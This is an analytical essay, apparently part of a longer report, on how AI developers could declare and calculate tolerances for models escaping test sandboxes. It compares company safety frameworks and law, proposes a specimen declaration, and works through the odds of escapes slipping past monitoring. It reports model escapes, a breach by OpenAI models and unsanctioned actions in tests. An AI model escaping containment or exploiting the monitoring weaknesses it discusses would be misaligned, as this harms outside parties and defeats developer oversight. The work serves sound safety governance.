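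Meta's framework of February 2025 has no numerical limit on risk either. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did set numerical criteria in August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The first criterion resembles the failure limits for rarely used industrial safeguards, which also cap the share of demands on which the safeguard fails. But both criteria apply to test scores, and a model could meet them easily and still have a high chance of escaping from a sandbox.

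Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Hardly any company had a quantitative risk tolerance, which Stelling and colleagues count among the most serious gaps. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. They also predate the third version of Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's Governance Framework, neither of which sets a quantitative risk tolerance.

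### Tests and internal use

Developers run many of their riskiest experiments before release, so a framework that covers only released models will miss many containment failures. OpenAI's Governance Framework applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. It does not specify which internal cases it covers.

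OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers important agents that only its staff use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's reason is that a model that can also act on its own for long periods might bypass sandboxes or monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track the other risks.

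OpenAI's framework still leaves a gap for models being tested. If OpenAI tests a High model's hacking ability in a sandbox with a few hundred runs, the test is not an external release and may not count as large-scale internal deployment. The framework requires security controls for such a model during development, but these are mainly ordinary measures for protecting systems and data from intruders. The specific safeguards against a misaligned model become mandatory only with wider use or at the Critical level.

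Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every public model and any internally deployed model that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from misalignment or from automating research. At a minimum, the internally deployed models covered include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model arrives between reports, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis of it. Anthropic doesn't define "internally deployed", so it is unclear whether a model run only in a short capability test would count.

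### When the declaration stops applying

A safety case holds only within its scope, and OpenAI's Governance Framework has a similar rule. For each model the framework covers, OpenAI documents why it considers the risk acceptable, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification may no longer hold. This could be the most useful record for an investigator. If one of the conditions was the sandbox gaining a route to the internet, and an engineer later added one, the justification may have lapsed before the model escaped. The framework does not list the conditions for any particular model, so an outsider would need OpenAI's internal documents to check this.

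Under EU law, OpenAI must also update its published report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the risk. Examples are further training that changes what the model can do, a new use that increases the risk, and a serious incident. If there is reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, the Preparedness Framework requires the company to check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. A containment failure would usually be such evidence, even if it did no harm.

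Anthropic, by contrast, must either keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. For example, if a Risk Report describes a sandbox as cut off from the internet and a configuration error connects it for a week, Anthropic would still comply with the policy if it reported the error. It should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

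Companies can also change what they tolerate in response to competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic may argue that its own models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. An investigator must therefore find out which standard was in force on the day of the failure.

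Precise commitments are easier to check, as Anthropic found in 2024. Its first policy required a round of evaluations every three months. In a review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had finished the latest round three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush. It also concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its policies more flexible. The added flexibility may well have been sensible, but it also makes a policy harder to break.

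### The unfinished rewrite at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capabilities and expected to update the Preparedness Framework before it had any. For Critical cyber capability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

The first such model was Astra. On 7 August 2026, before the update, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in this upcoming model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold, while some work on Astra continued under stricter security.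 The company also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported as a rewrite of OpenAI's main security document. Astra and a July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI models prompted the rewrite. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the company as saying that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

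No new version seems to have appeared by late November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework for this. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level of AI capability and make it hard for the arguments to match those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI described its safeguards further in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November.

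It is hard to tell whether OpenAI broke its own rule. An expectation that it would update the framework is weaker than a commitment to do so. The instruction to halt is firmer, but it applies only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. The framework includes no test for whether the stricter controls of August were adequate.

Those controls are easier to check than the framework. OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to gain unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. This has the same form as the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, and engineers can test for it. If OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

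*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives further details of the November statement. It reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These figures limit how long a failure lasts after someone notices it, but not how often failures happen.

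### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and follow it if their annual revenue is above $500 million. They must describe how they assess catastrophic risk, including the risk from a model that circumvents oversight during internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by the figures OpenAI uses, but counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards the total of 50. It does not set an acceptable probability or require developers to choose one.

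Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a company failing to follow its own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. For OpenAI, that framework is the Governance Framework. Anthropic covers its SB 53 duties in a separate compliance framework, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically breach the law.

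Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. An escape that injures nobody and causes no catastrophic harm counts only if the model used deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that reached the internet through a misconfigured firewall, without deceiving anybody, would not meet this definition.

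The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It goes further than SB 53 on tolerance, because signatories must state and justify their criteria for accepting each systemic risk. The usual method is to define measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and to add a safety margin. OpenAI's tiers follow this pattern. Signatories may keep developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimates can be qualitative, so a company can apparently meet the requirement without writing down a probability.

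The Code's reporting rules cover smaller events than California's do. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, even if nobody dies. Such a breach can include a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it work) to another system.

### Could a harmless escape breach any of these documents?

Suppose that a model under test gets out of its sandbox, loads a public web page and changes nothing. The main frameworks neither allow this event nor forbid it, because they set no tolerance for minor failures. The developer could not correctly claim that the escape was within its declared tolerance, and a critic could not show that it had exceeded one. The escape could still breach some narrower commitments:

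| Document | Would the escape breach it? | What could make it a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not by itself | OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards that the model's capability level required, or did not review them afterwards. |
| OpenAI's Governance Framework | Possibly | The sandbox lacked the network restrictions that the document describes. |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Not by itself | A Risk Report had described the control that failed, and Anthropic did not report a noteworthy deviation. |
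| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Not by itself | The company had skipped a safety case review that the framework required. |
| OpenAI's security standards of August 2026 | Possibly | One compromised workload was enough to reach the internet. |

The entry for OpenAI's Governance Framework depends on one sentence in a list of security measures: "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". This means that programs in the sandbox cannot freely send data out. If OpenAI had left a test sandbox open to the internet by mistake, the sentence would have been untrue of that sandbox. If the model got out through an unknown flaw in a properly restricted sandbox, the sentence would still be true. But the words "by default" allow for exceptions, and the sentence appears under the heading of insider threats, so OpenAI could argue that it concerns dishonest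 staff, not tests of autonomous models.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may argue that the risk is low partly because a model consistently follows instructions. The framework lists "trying to escape a container" as an example of evidence against that claim. An escape attempt could therefore weaken the case for accepting a much larger risk, even if the sandbox held.

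## Should the tolerance be a number, and what would it have to say?

AI companies mostly describe the risk they accept with words such as "acceptable" or "manageable". The case for numbers is that people can compare them, add them up and find out if one was wrong.

### What a number adds

Words for probability have no fixed meaning. The University of Bergen's *Risk acceptance criteria for probability and consequences in the HSE field* (2015) defines a "highly improbable" event as one that happens less than once in ten years. The FAA's "extremely improbable" means about once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Both institutions define their terms, so a careful reader won't confuse them. If an AI company calls an escape improbable without defining the word, readers can't tell which of these frequencies is closer to what the company means.

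Words for severity cause similar problems. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* compared how seven EU countries analysed accident risks and found that "worst case", "worst conceivable" and "worst credible" were too poorly defined for people to understand the differences between them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that "meaningful uplift", a phrase AI companies use for help with making biological weapons, refers to a real danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

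*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies should start experimenting with risk thresholds, its term for risk tolerances, alongside the capability thresholds most already use. One advantage is that different dangers can be measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so a company can see whether it is focusing its safety effort where the risk is greatest.

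Risks expressed in the same unit can also be added together. US regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. They later replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is roughly the sum of the old limits. If each original limit had been "low", regulators couldn't have worked out a combined limit from them.

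Choosing a number in advance also makes it harder for a company to loosen its standard later. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they know how large it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of their review of twelve company frameworks, adds that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. Without one, a company still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders have to guess what that level is.

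### False precision and missing data

A guess stated as a precise figure can look like a measurement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led survey, warns that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

Only the tolerance has to be exact. A developer can set a limit of 1 in 100 while admitting that its estimate of the actual risk is rough. It can give the estimate as a range and leave a margin between the top of the range and the limit. The EU's Code of Practice requires this kind of margin to allow for problems such as tests that missed some of a model's abilities. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often leave it out.

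A range is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. The *Reactor Safety Study* published a range, and its reviewers were certain it was too narrow.

Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds is that AI risk is hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well how AI systems work or why they fail. Knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical data for loss of control.

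Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, think companies should publish numbers for their uncertainty anyway, even if the numbers are guesses, and revise them as understanding improves. Their essay is part of a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They reviewed five company frameworks, the newest from March 2025, and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or described a way to estimate probabilities.

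Collman and colleagues use the example of Anthropic's 2025 policy, which left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the danger was not well enough understood. They argue that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would have justified leaving it out, but that a lack of understanding does not. They also expect critics to attack any numbers the companies publish, and see that criticism as the main reason to publish them.

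Collman and colleagues believe that superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster, and they suspect that companies avoid giving numbers because honest ones would make them look reckless. Even a reader who rejects both views can accept that a guess is easier to correct when it is stated with reasons than when it is left as an unstated assumption.

The lack of data is also less of a problem for sandboxes than for global catastrophes. A developer may do thousands of test runs a year and can count the minor escapes. But it will have almost no direct evidence about severe ones, so any figure for them must rest on expert judgement and a model of how they could happen.

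### How much the number should decide

Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. They would have a company choose a risk threshold, map the ways its models could cause harm, and then work out the level of capability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. Staff would then make most decisions by testing for that capability, which is easier to measure than risk.

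A company can also compare its risk estimate with the threshold directly. Exceeding the threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to carry out another round of tests. It need not stop the project automatically. Koessler and colleagues would give the thresholds more weight if risk estimates became more reliable.

Collman and colleagues want a firmer rule. If the estimated risk is too high, a company should either stop or state explicitly why it thinks continuing is worthwhile. Both positions allow a company to go ahead for reasons that the number does not capture, so they are closer than they seem. The main disagreement is whether it is worse for a company to rely on a bad estimate or to hide that it has none.

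A number is useful to a later investigation even if it was only one of several considerations, because the investigator can still compare it with what happened. But the developer has to record beforehand what exceeding the number would lead to. Otherwise, the developer could cite the number when a failure falls within it and dismiss it as background when a failure exceeds it.

### A licence to fail

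If a developer declares that it will accept one escape in five years, its staff may treat that escape as an allowance. They may also stop improving the sandbox once the estimated escape rate falls below the limit.

Under the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*, an offshore oil operator's criteria set an upper limit on acceptable risk, and the operator must always consider reducing the risk further, even when it is already within the limit. The operator also may not use a risk calculation to set aside a specific safety requirement. Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle has a similar effect.

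A developer could adopt the same rule for its sandboxes. The developer should also rule out trading one kind of risk for another. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which a company may accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. In containment, this principle could let a developer excuse the theft of a stranger's data because it had prevented many harmless page loads.

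### Gaming the estimate

A numerical limit gives a developer a reason to produce an estimate just below it. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company could exploit the subjectivity of risk estimates to get the result it wants, and that expressing that result as a number would make it look more credible.

One proposal is for regulators to verify the estimates or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. Another is to split a risk into stages and ask different people about each. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with ideas for a weapon, while another considers acquiring the materials. No single assessor then knows what answer would bring the total below the limit. For a sandbox, the stages could be the model trying to escape, the model finding a flaw, and monitoring failing to stop it in time.

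Assessors who estimate the stages separately may overlook a cause common to more than one of them. For example, a model skilled enough to find the flaw may also be skilled enough to evade the monitoring. Somebody therefore has to examine the stages together before multiplying the probabilities.

Developers could also manipulate the definitions. Suppose a company allows a 1% yearly chance of a serious escape from each test environment. If it divides one environment into ten and keeps the same limit for each, it raises the total chance it allows to nearly 10%. A company can avoid this problem by declaring a limit for all its environments combined as well as for each one.

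Defining the tolerance by comparison with other models creates another loophole. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many AI companies measure marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and that of a baseline such as an earlier model or a competitor's. If each model is only slightly riskier than the last, the total risk can keep rising without anybody noticing. A containment tolerance should therefore be an absolute frequency.

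### Anthropic's preference for arguments

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and prefers to describe what a developer should have to argue. For example, a developer whose models have extensive access to sensitive systems should make a "strong argument" that the models will not carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

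Anthropic has some experience to support this view. In 2024 it dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer from its testing rules because the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer to keep between a model and a capability threshold. It also found that specific testing methods could become outdated as research advanced.

The disadvantage is that people may disagree about what makes an argument strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the arguments. Until that happens, trust is the policy's central principle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, because Anthropic relies on flexible arguments and can change the policy's contents at any time.

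Anthropic's objection applies to lists of controls, and a numerical tolerance doesn't require such a list. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage of risk thresholds, which leave the company free to choose its safeguards and replace them when better ones appear. A developer could commit to no more than one serious escape in 2 million runs and choose how to argue that its sandbox met the target.

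Specialists in conventional safety engineering also combine the two. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI researchers who want to turn safety cases into rigid standards, because a safety case is supposed to develop along with the system. But the risk assessment supporting it still has to set out an acceptable level of risk. Without that assessment, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided.

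### Who should choose the number

The developer is the obvious candidate to set the tolerance, since it knows its sandbox best and can change it fastest. Norway lets each offshore oil operator set its own criteria, and the EU's Code of Practice also leaves the choice to AI companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must define their criteria beforehand so that they can't adjust their tolerance shortly before releasing a model.

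Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, criticise the Norwegian system. Using expected utility theory, which weighs the value of each outcome by its probability, they conclude that criteria set by industry would not generally serve society's interests, and that the authorities should set any criteria that are used.

A company's interests can diverge from society's. Suppose a developer could spend $200,000 on a second barrier that would prevent an escape. The escape would cost the developer $1 million and other people $9 million. If the developer counts only its own losses, the barrier is worth buying when the chance of an escape is above 20%. If it counts everyone's losses, that threshold falls to 2%. Making the developer pay for all the damage would also lower its threshold to 2%, provided that victims could trace the damage to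 the developer and the developer could afford to pay.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, though they want companies to start setting them now. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can settle acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and that no major jurisdiction has yet done so. Aviation had an accident record to work from, but many uses of AI have neither such a record nor a public consensus.

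*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the project's worked example, this reduces the chance of catastrophe during a period of very rapid AI progress from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are judgements made for a scenario, so they illustrate the proposal but are not evidence that it would work.

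Regulators might not agree on a number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Regulators would also need enough expertise to check a company's estimates, and might have to make their own.

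The people exposed to the risk should be heard too. In some fields a risk is acceptable only if those affected consent to it, but this is impractical for containment because nobody knows in advance whose computer an escaped model will reach. A regulator could consult the public instead, as the NRC did on its safety goals, or convene a panel that includes businesses and hospitals whose systems might be affected. The developers that Stelling and colleagues reviewed received almost all zeros for seeking outside guidance about their tolerances, and none had documented a process for setting them.

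Who should set the limit depends on who would bear the harm. A developer can reasonably decide how often it will tolerate a model reaching a restricted part of its own network, as long as the model can do no damage elsewhere from there. For harm to outsiders, a public authority should set the upper limit and the developer should be free to set a stricter one. Until an authority sets one, the developer has to choose its own limit and should at least record whom it consulted.

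### What the developer has to write down

A number alone would settle few disputes, because "one in 100,000" could refer to runs, days or models, and "escape" could mean anything from a blocked connection attempt to a stolen database.

The developer should first define the event in terms that someone can check against logs, then set a separate limit for each band of severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing limits for AI misuse on expected harm, which would let outsiders compare companies. A single figure for expected harm would be too coarse for containment. A 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected loss of $100,000, but few people would find them equally acceptable.

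The unit of exposure should match the activity. Counting runs suits a test environment where the workload varies from week to week, while counting months may suit an agent that works continuously. Either way, the developer should state how much activity it plans.

For each band, the developer has to state a tolerance, an estimate of the true rate, and how confident it is that the true rate is below the tolerance. The estimate will hold only for certain workloads, models and safeguards, so the developer also has to list these and specify which changes would invalidate it.

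Finally, an investigator needs proof that nobody edited the declaration after the failure. The developer can deposit a dated copy with an outside body. If the text contains security details, the developer can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Even a small edit would change the code, so anyone later given the original can check that it hasn't changed.

### A specimen declaration

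The following declaration is for a hypothetical developer that tests its models' hacking ability. Its figures, including the estimates, are illustrative, not recommendations.

1. This declaration covers tests in which a model attacks simulated targets in Cyber Environment A between 1 January and 31 December 2027. It does not cover training or everyday use by staff.
2. An event occurs when a model sends data to, or runs a command on, any system that is not on the attached list of permitted systems. This includes getting a person or another program to do so. Staff must log attempts that the controls block, but these are not events.
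3. A run is one attempt by one copy of a model at one task. We will carry out no more than 20,000 runs.
4. We will accept events at no more than the rates in the table below. We are 90% confident that the true rate in each band is below its limit. The estimates for bands 2 and 3 rest mainly on a risk model and expert judgement.
5. Escapes with the same cause count as one event, in the band that fits their combined harm. An escape that begins after staff have learned of the cause counts separately.
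6. We assume that no model is more capable than Model A on the attached hacking tests, and that models may not refuse harmful requests. We also assume that the only connection to the outside is a server for downloading code, and that monitoring alerts staff to a suspected escape within ten minutes.
7. Our estimates lapse if any of these assumptions becomes false, if staff discover a usable route out, if we exceed 20,000 runs, or if an event occurs in band 2 or 3. Testing must then stop until we have approved new estimates. The limits remain in force, and we do not accept the risk of any run that starts before that approval.
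8. These limits are not targets. We will add any further safeguard unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. A low rate in one band does not excuse a high rate in another.
9. If an estimate rises above its limit, testing stops and the board must decide whether it may resume. The attached record names the people who chose the limits, their reasons and the outsiders they consulted.
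10. An outside auditor holds a dated copy of this declaration, and we have published its hash. Any change requires a new version and a public explanation.

| Band | What happens | Limit per run | Expected events in 20,000 runs at the limit | Estimated rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | The model reaches an outside system but obtains only public information and changes nothing. | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 400,000 |
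| 2. Serious | The model obtains private data, uses someone's password or changes an outside system. Losses are below $1 million and nobody is injured. | 1 in 2 million | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million |
| 3. Severe | Someone is injured, losses reach $1 million, or the model copies its own weights to an outside system. | 1 in 200 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 2 billion |

Clause 7 separates the estimate from the tolerance so that a change in the sandbox doesn't cancel the whole declaration. Otherwise, after an escape, a developer could argue that no limit applied because an engineer had opened a firewall. Under the specimen, the open firewall counts against the developer, because testing should have stopped.

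### Which disputes each wording would settle

Suppose the developer had instead written, "We assess the risk of a containment failure in Cyber Environment A as low." The table compares how each wording would help in later disputes.

| Dispute | "The risk is low" | Specimen declaration |
|---|---|---|
| A model loads a public web page, and the developer denies that this was a containment failure. | Not settled, because the developer never defined a failure. | It was an event in band 1. |
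| A model uses a stolen password to read private files, and the developer calls the escape minor. | Not settled, because there are no severity bands. | It was an event in band 2. |
| Two unrelated minor escapes happen in a year, and critics say this is too many. | Not settled, because "low" has no frequency. | If the true rate were at the limit, two or more would have less than a 2% chance. |
| The model that escaped was more capable than any the developer had assessed. | Not settled, unless other records show which models the assessment covered. | The estimates had lapsed, and testing should have stopped. |
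| The developer says it had always regarded such escapes as acceptable. | Not settled, because almost any escape is compatible with a low risk. | An investigator can check the dated copy. |

Neither wording would settle whether the limits were reasonable. In the specimen, the developer accepts a 1 in 100 chance that a model will commit a band 2 intrusion on a stranger's system or data during the year. An investigator could find out who chose that figure and why, but the stranger might still object to it. Writing down the estimates doesn't prove them right either, so an investigator has to examine the evidence behind them.

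## How could a containment risk be calculated, and what evidence could support it?

The developer in the specimen declaration estimated that minor escapes would happen about once in 400,000 runs, but it planned only 20,000 runs for the year. That is too few to measure the rate from logs, so the developer has to estimate it from a description of how escapes happen, using test results for as many steps as possible and judgement for the rest.

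### Adapting PRA to AI

In industries such as nuclear power, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can often start from the failure rates of parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this doesn't carry over to a modern AI model. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Developers don't write its decision rules by hand, and further training can change them. The model may also fail in ways that no analyst anticipated.

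In a sandbox, the AI model is only one part of the system. The firewall, network settings and stored passwords are ordinary engineering, which staff can test in the usual ways. But a capable model may search for weak points, so a failure rate measured under everyday traffic is a poor guide to how often the firewall will fail against it.

Wisakanto and colleagues keep the structure of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) but change how assessors fill it in. Assessors start with a taxonomy of an AI system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access. This should stop them from assessing only the dangers people already talk about. They then trace how those aspects could cause harm. To estimate the likelihood of each path to harm, they break it into smaller parts, compare each part with reference examples, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement.

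The results are bands, for example "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", because the data are too limited to support single values. A workbook combines them into a risk report card. Bands reflect the uncertainty better than point estimates, but multiplying three bands that each span a factor of ten gives a range that spans a factor of 1,000. A range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 would not show whether a sandbox meets a limit of 1 in 100,000.

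*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews a wider set of tools. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a non-profit. They define risk modelling as two tasks that analysts must do together: setting out the steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. Analysts can set out the steps using fault trees and event trees, the diagrams engineers use for chemical plants.

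A Bayesian network represents events that affect one another as a diagram, in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. For a sandbox, the network could include one probability that monitoring misses an escape if monitoring is intact, and another if the escape has disabled it. Multiplying a single probability for each safeguard would leave out that difference.

Where there are no data, Touzet and colleagues recommend structured expert elicitation. Analysts ask several experts for probabilities and check their calibration. Events that a well-calibrated expert calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. A computer can then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every input, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. A regulator could compare the resulting spread of possible risks with a tolerance.

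Practice is well behind these proposals, although Wisakanto and colleagues have made their workbook available to developers, evaluators and regulators. Touzet and colleagues found that most published scenarios dealt with a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually left out part of the path to harm. Published risk estimates were largely measurements of what models can do, which are only inputs to a risk calculation.

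Touzet and colleagues also surveyed five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. They doubt that developers can give strong guarantees about today's opaque AI models. A sandbox can partly compensate. Removing a machine's physical connection to other networks blocks every escape route that uses that connection, so nobody has to estimate how the model would behave if it were there.

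### A worked example

Suppose a developer carries out 10,000 agent runs a month and wants to know how often a model will get out of the sandbox without anyone noticing. Three things have to happen in the same run: the model tries to reach something outside the sandbox, the sandbox fails to stop it, and monitoring misses it. The figures here are invented.

1. The exposure is 10,000 × 12 = 120,000 runs a year.
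2. The model tests the boundary in 1% of runs, which makes 1,200 attempts a year.
3. The sandbox fails in 0.1% of those attempts, which makes 1.2 escapes a year.
4. Monitoring misses 5% of those escapes, which leaves 0.06 undetected escapes a year, or about one every 17 years.

In one line:

120,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.06 per year

A fault tree could give the figure for the sandbox. For example, a 0.06% risk from configuration mistakes and a 0.04% risk from unknown software flaws would add up to 0.1%.

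Each percentage applies only to the cases left over from the step before, so the 0.1% is the chance that the sandbox fails once a model has tested it. If staff had calculated 0.1% as a share of all runs, the figure would already include how rarely models test the boundary, and multiplying it by 1% would make the risk look a hundred times too small.

The developer also has to compare the right result with its tolerance. The specimen declaration counts every escape, noticed or not, so the relevant figure is 1.2 escapes a year, or 1 in 100,000 runs, which is exactly the specimen's limit for minor escapes. Monitoring gives staff a chance to stop the run before a minor escape becomes a serious one, but it doesn't prevent the minor escape.

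The calculation so far assumes that monitoring works equally well whatever happens to the sandbox. Suppose instead that 10% of sandbox failures also disable monitoring, perhaps because both depend on the same server. Monitoring then misses all of that 10% and 5% of the other 90%:

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.145

Monitoring misses 14.5% of escapes, so at 1.2 escapes a year, about 0.17 a year go undetected. If monitoring is not running, every escape goes undetected.

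| Monitoring | Share of escapes missed | Undetected escapes per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently of the sandbox | 5% | 0.06 | 6% |
| Fails along with the sandbox 10% of the time | 14.5% | 0.17 | 16% |
| Is not running | 100% | 1.2 | 70% |

A developer can use the calculation to decide what to repair. Suppose better monitoring software misses 1% of escapes instead of 5%. If the safeguards are independent, undetected escapes fall from 0.06 a year to 0.012. If the safeguards share a server, undetected escapes fall only from 0.17 to 0.13, because most of the remaining risk comes from failures that disable monitoring. Moving monitoring to its own server would reduce undetected escapes to 0.06 a year without any change to the software.

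Monitoring outages matter as much as accuracy. If independent monitoring is switched off for one month of the year, that month adds 0.1 undetected escapes and the other eleven add 0.055, for a total of about 0.16, almost as high as with the shared server. An investigator should therefore ask for records of when monitoring was running as well as its test scores.

The 10% is probably the hardest of these figures to support with data. With 1.2 sandbox failures a year, the developer would see about 12 in a decade, and only about one would have disabled monitoring. The developer could break parts of the system on purpose and see what else stops working, or ask experts. Suppose three experts put the share at 2%, 10% and 30%. The estimates for undetected escapes would be 0.08, 0.17 and 0.40 a year. Reporting only the middle estimate would hide the fivefold difference between the lowest and the highest.

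The other inputs are uncertain as well. If each of the original three percentages has a margin of error of a factor of three, like the numbers in the distillation column example, the 90% range is 0.009 to 0.4 undetected escapes a year. If all three are too low by that factor, the true figure is 1.6 a year.

A more cautious developer would not count on the model behaving well. In July 2026, models took unsanctioned actions against real people during UK AISI's own tests. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. In the worked example, this means replacing the 1% with 100%, which raises the estimate from 0.06 undetected escapes a year to 6. Bringing it back to 0.06 would require a sandbox that fails no more than once in 100,000 attempts. Such a sandbox would be expensive to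 build and harder to work in, but the estimate would no longer depend on predicting what the model will try.

### What a clean record proves

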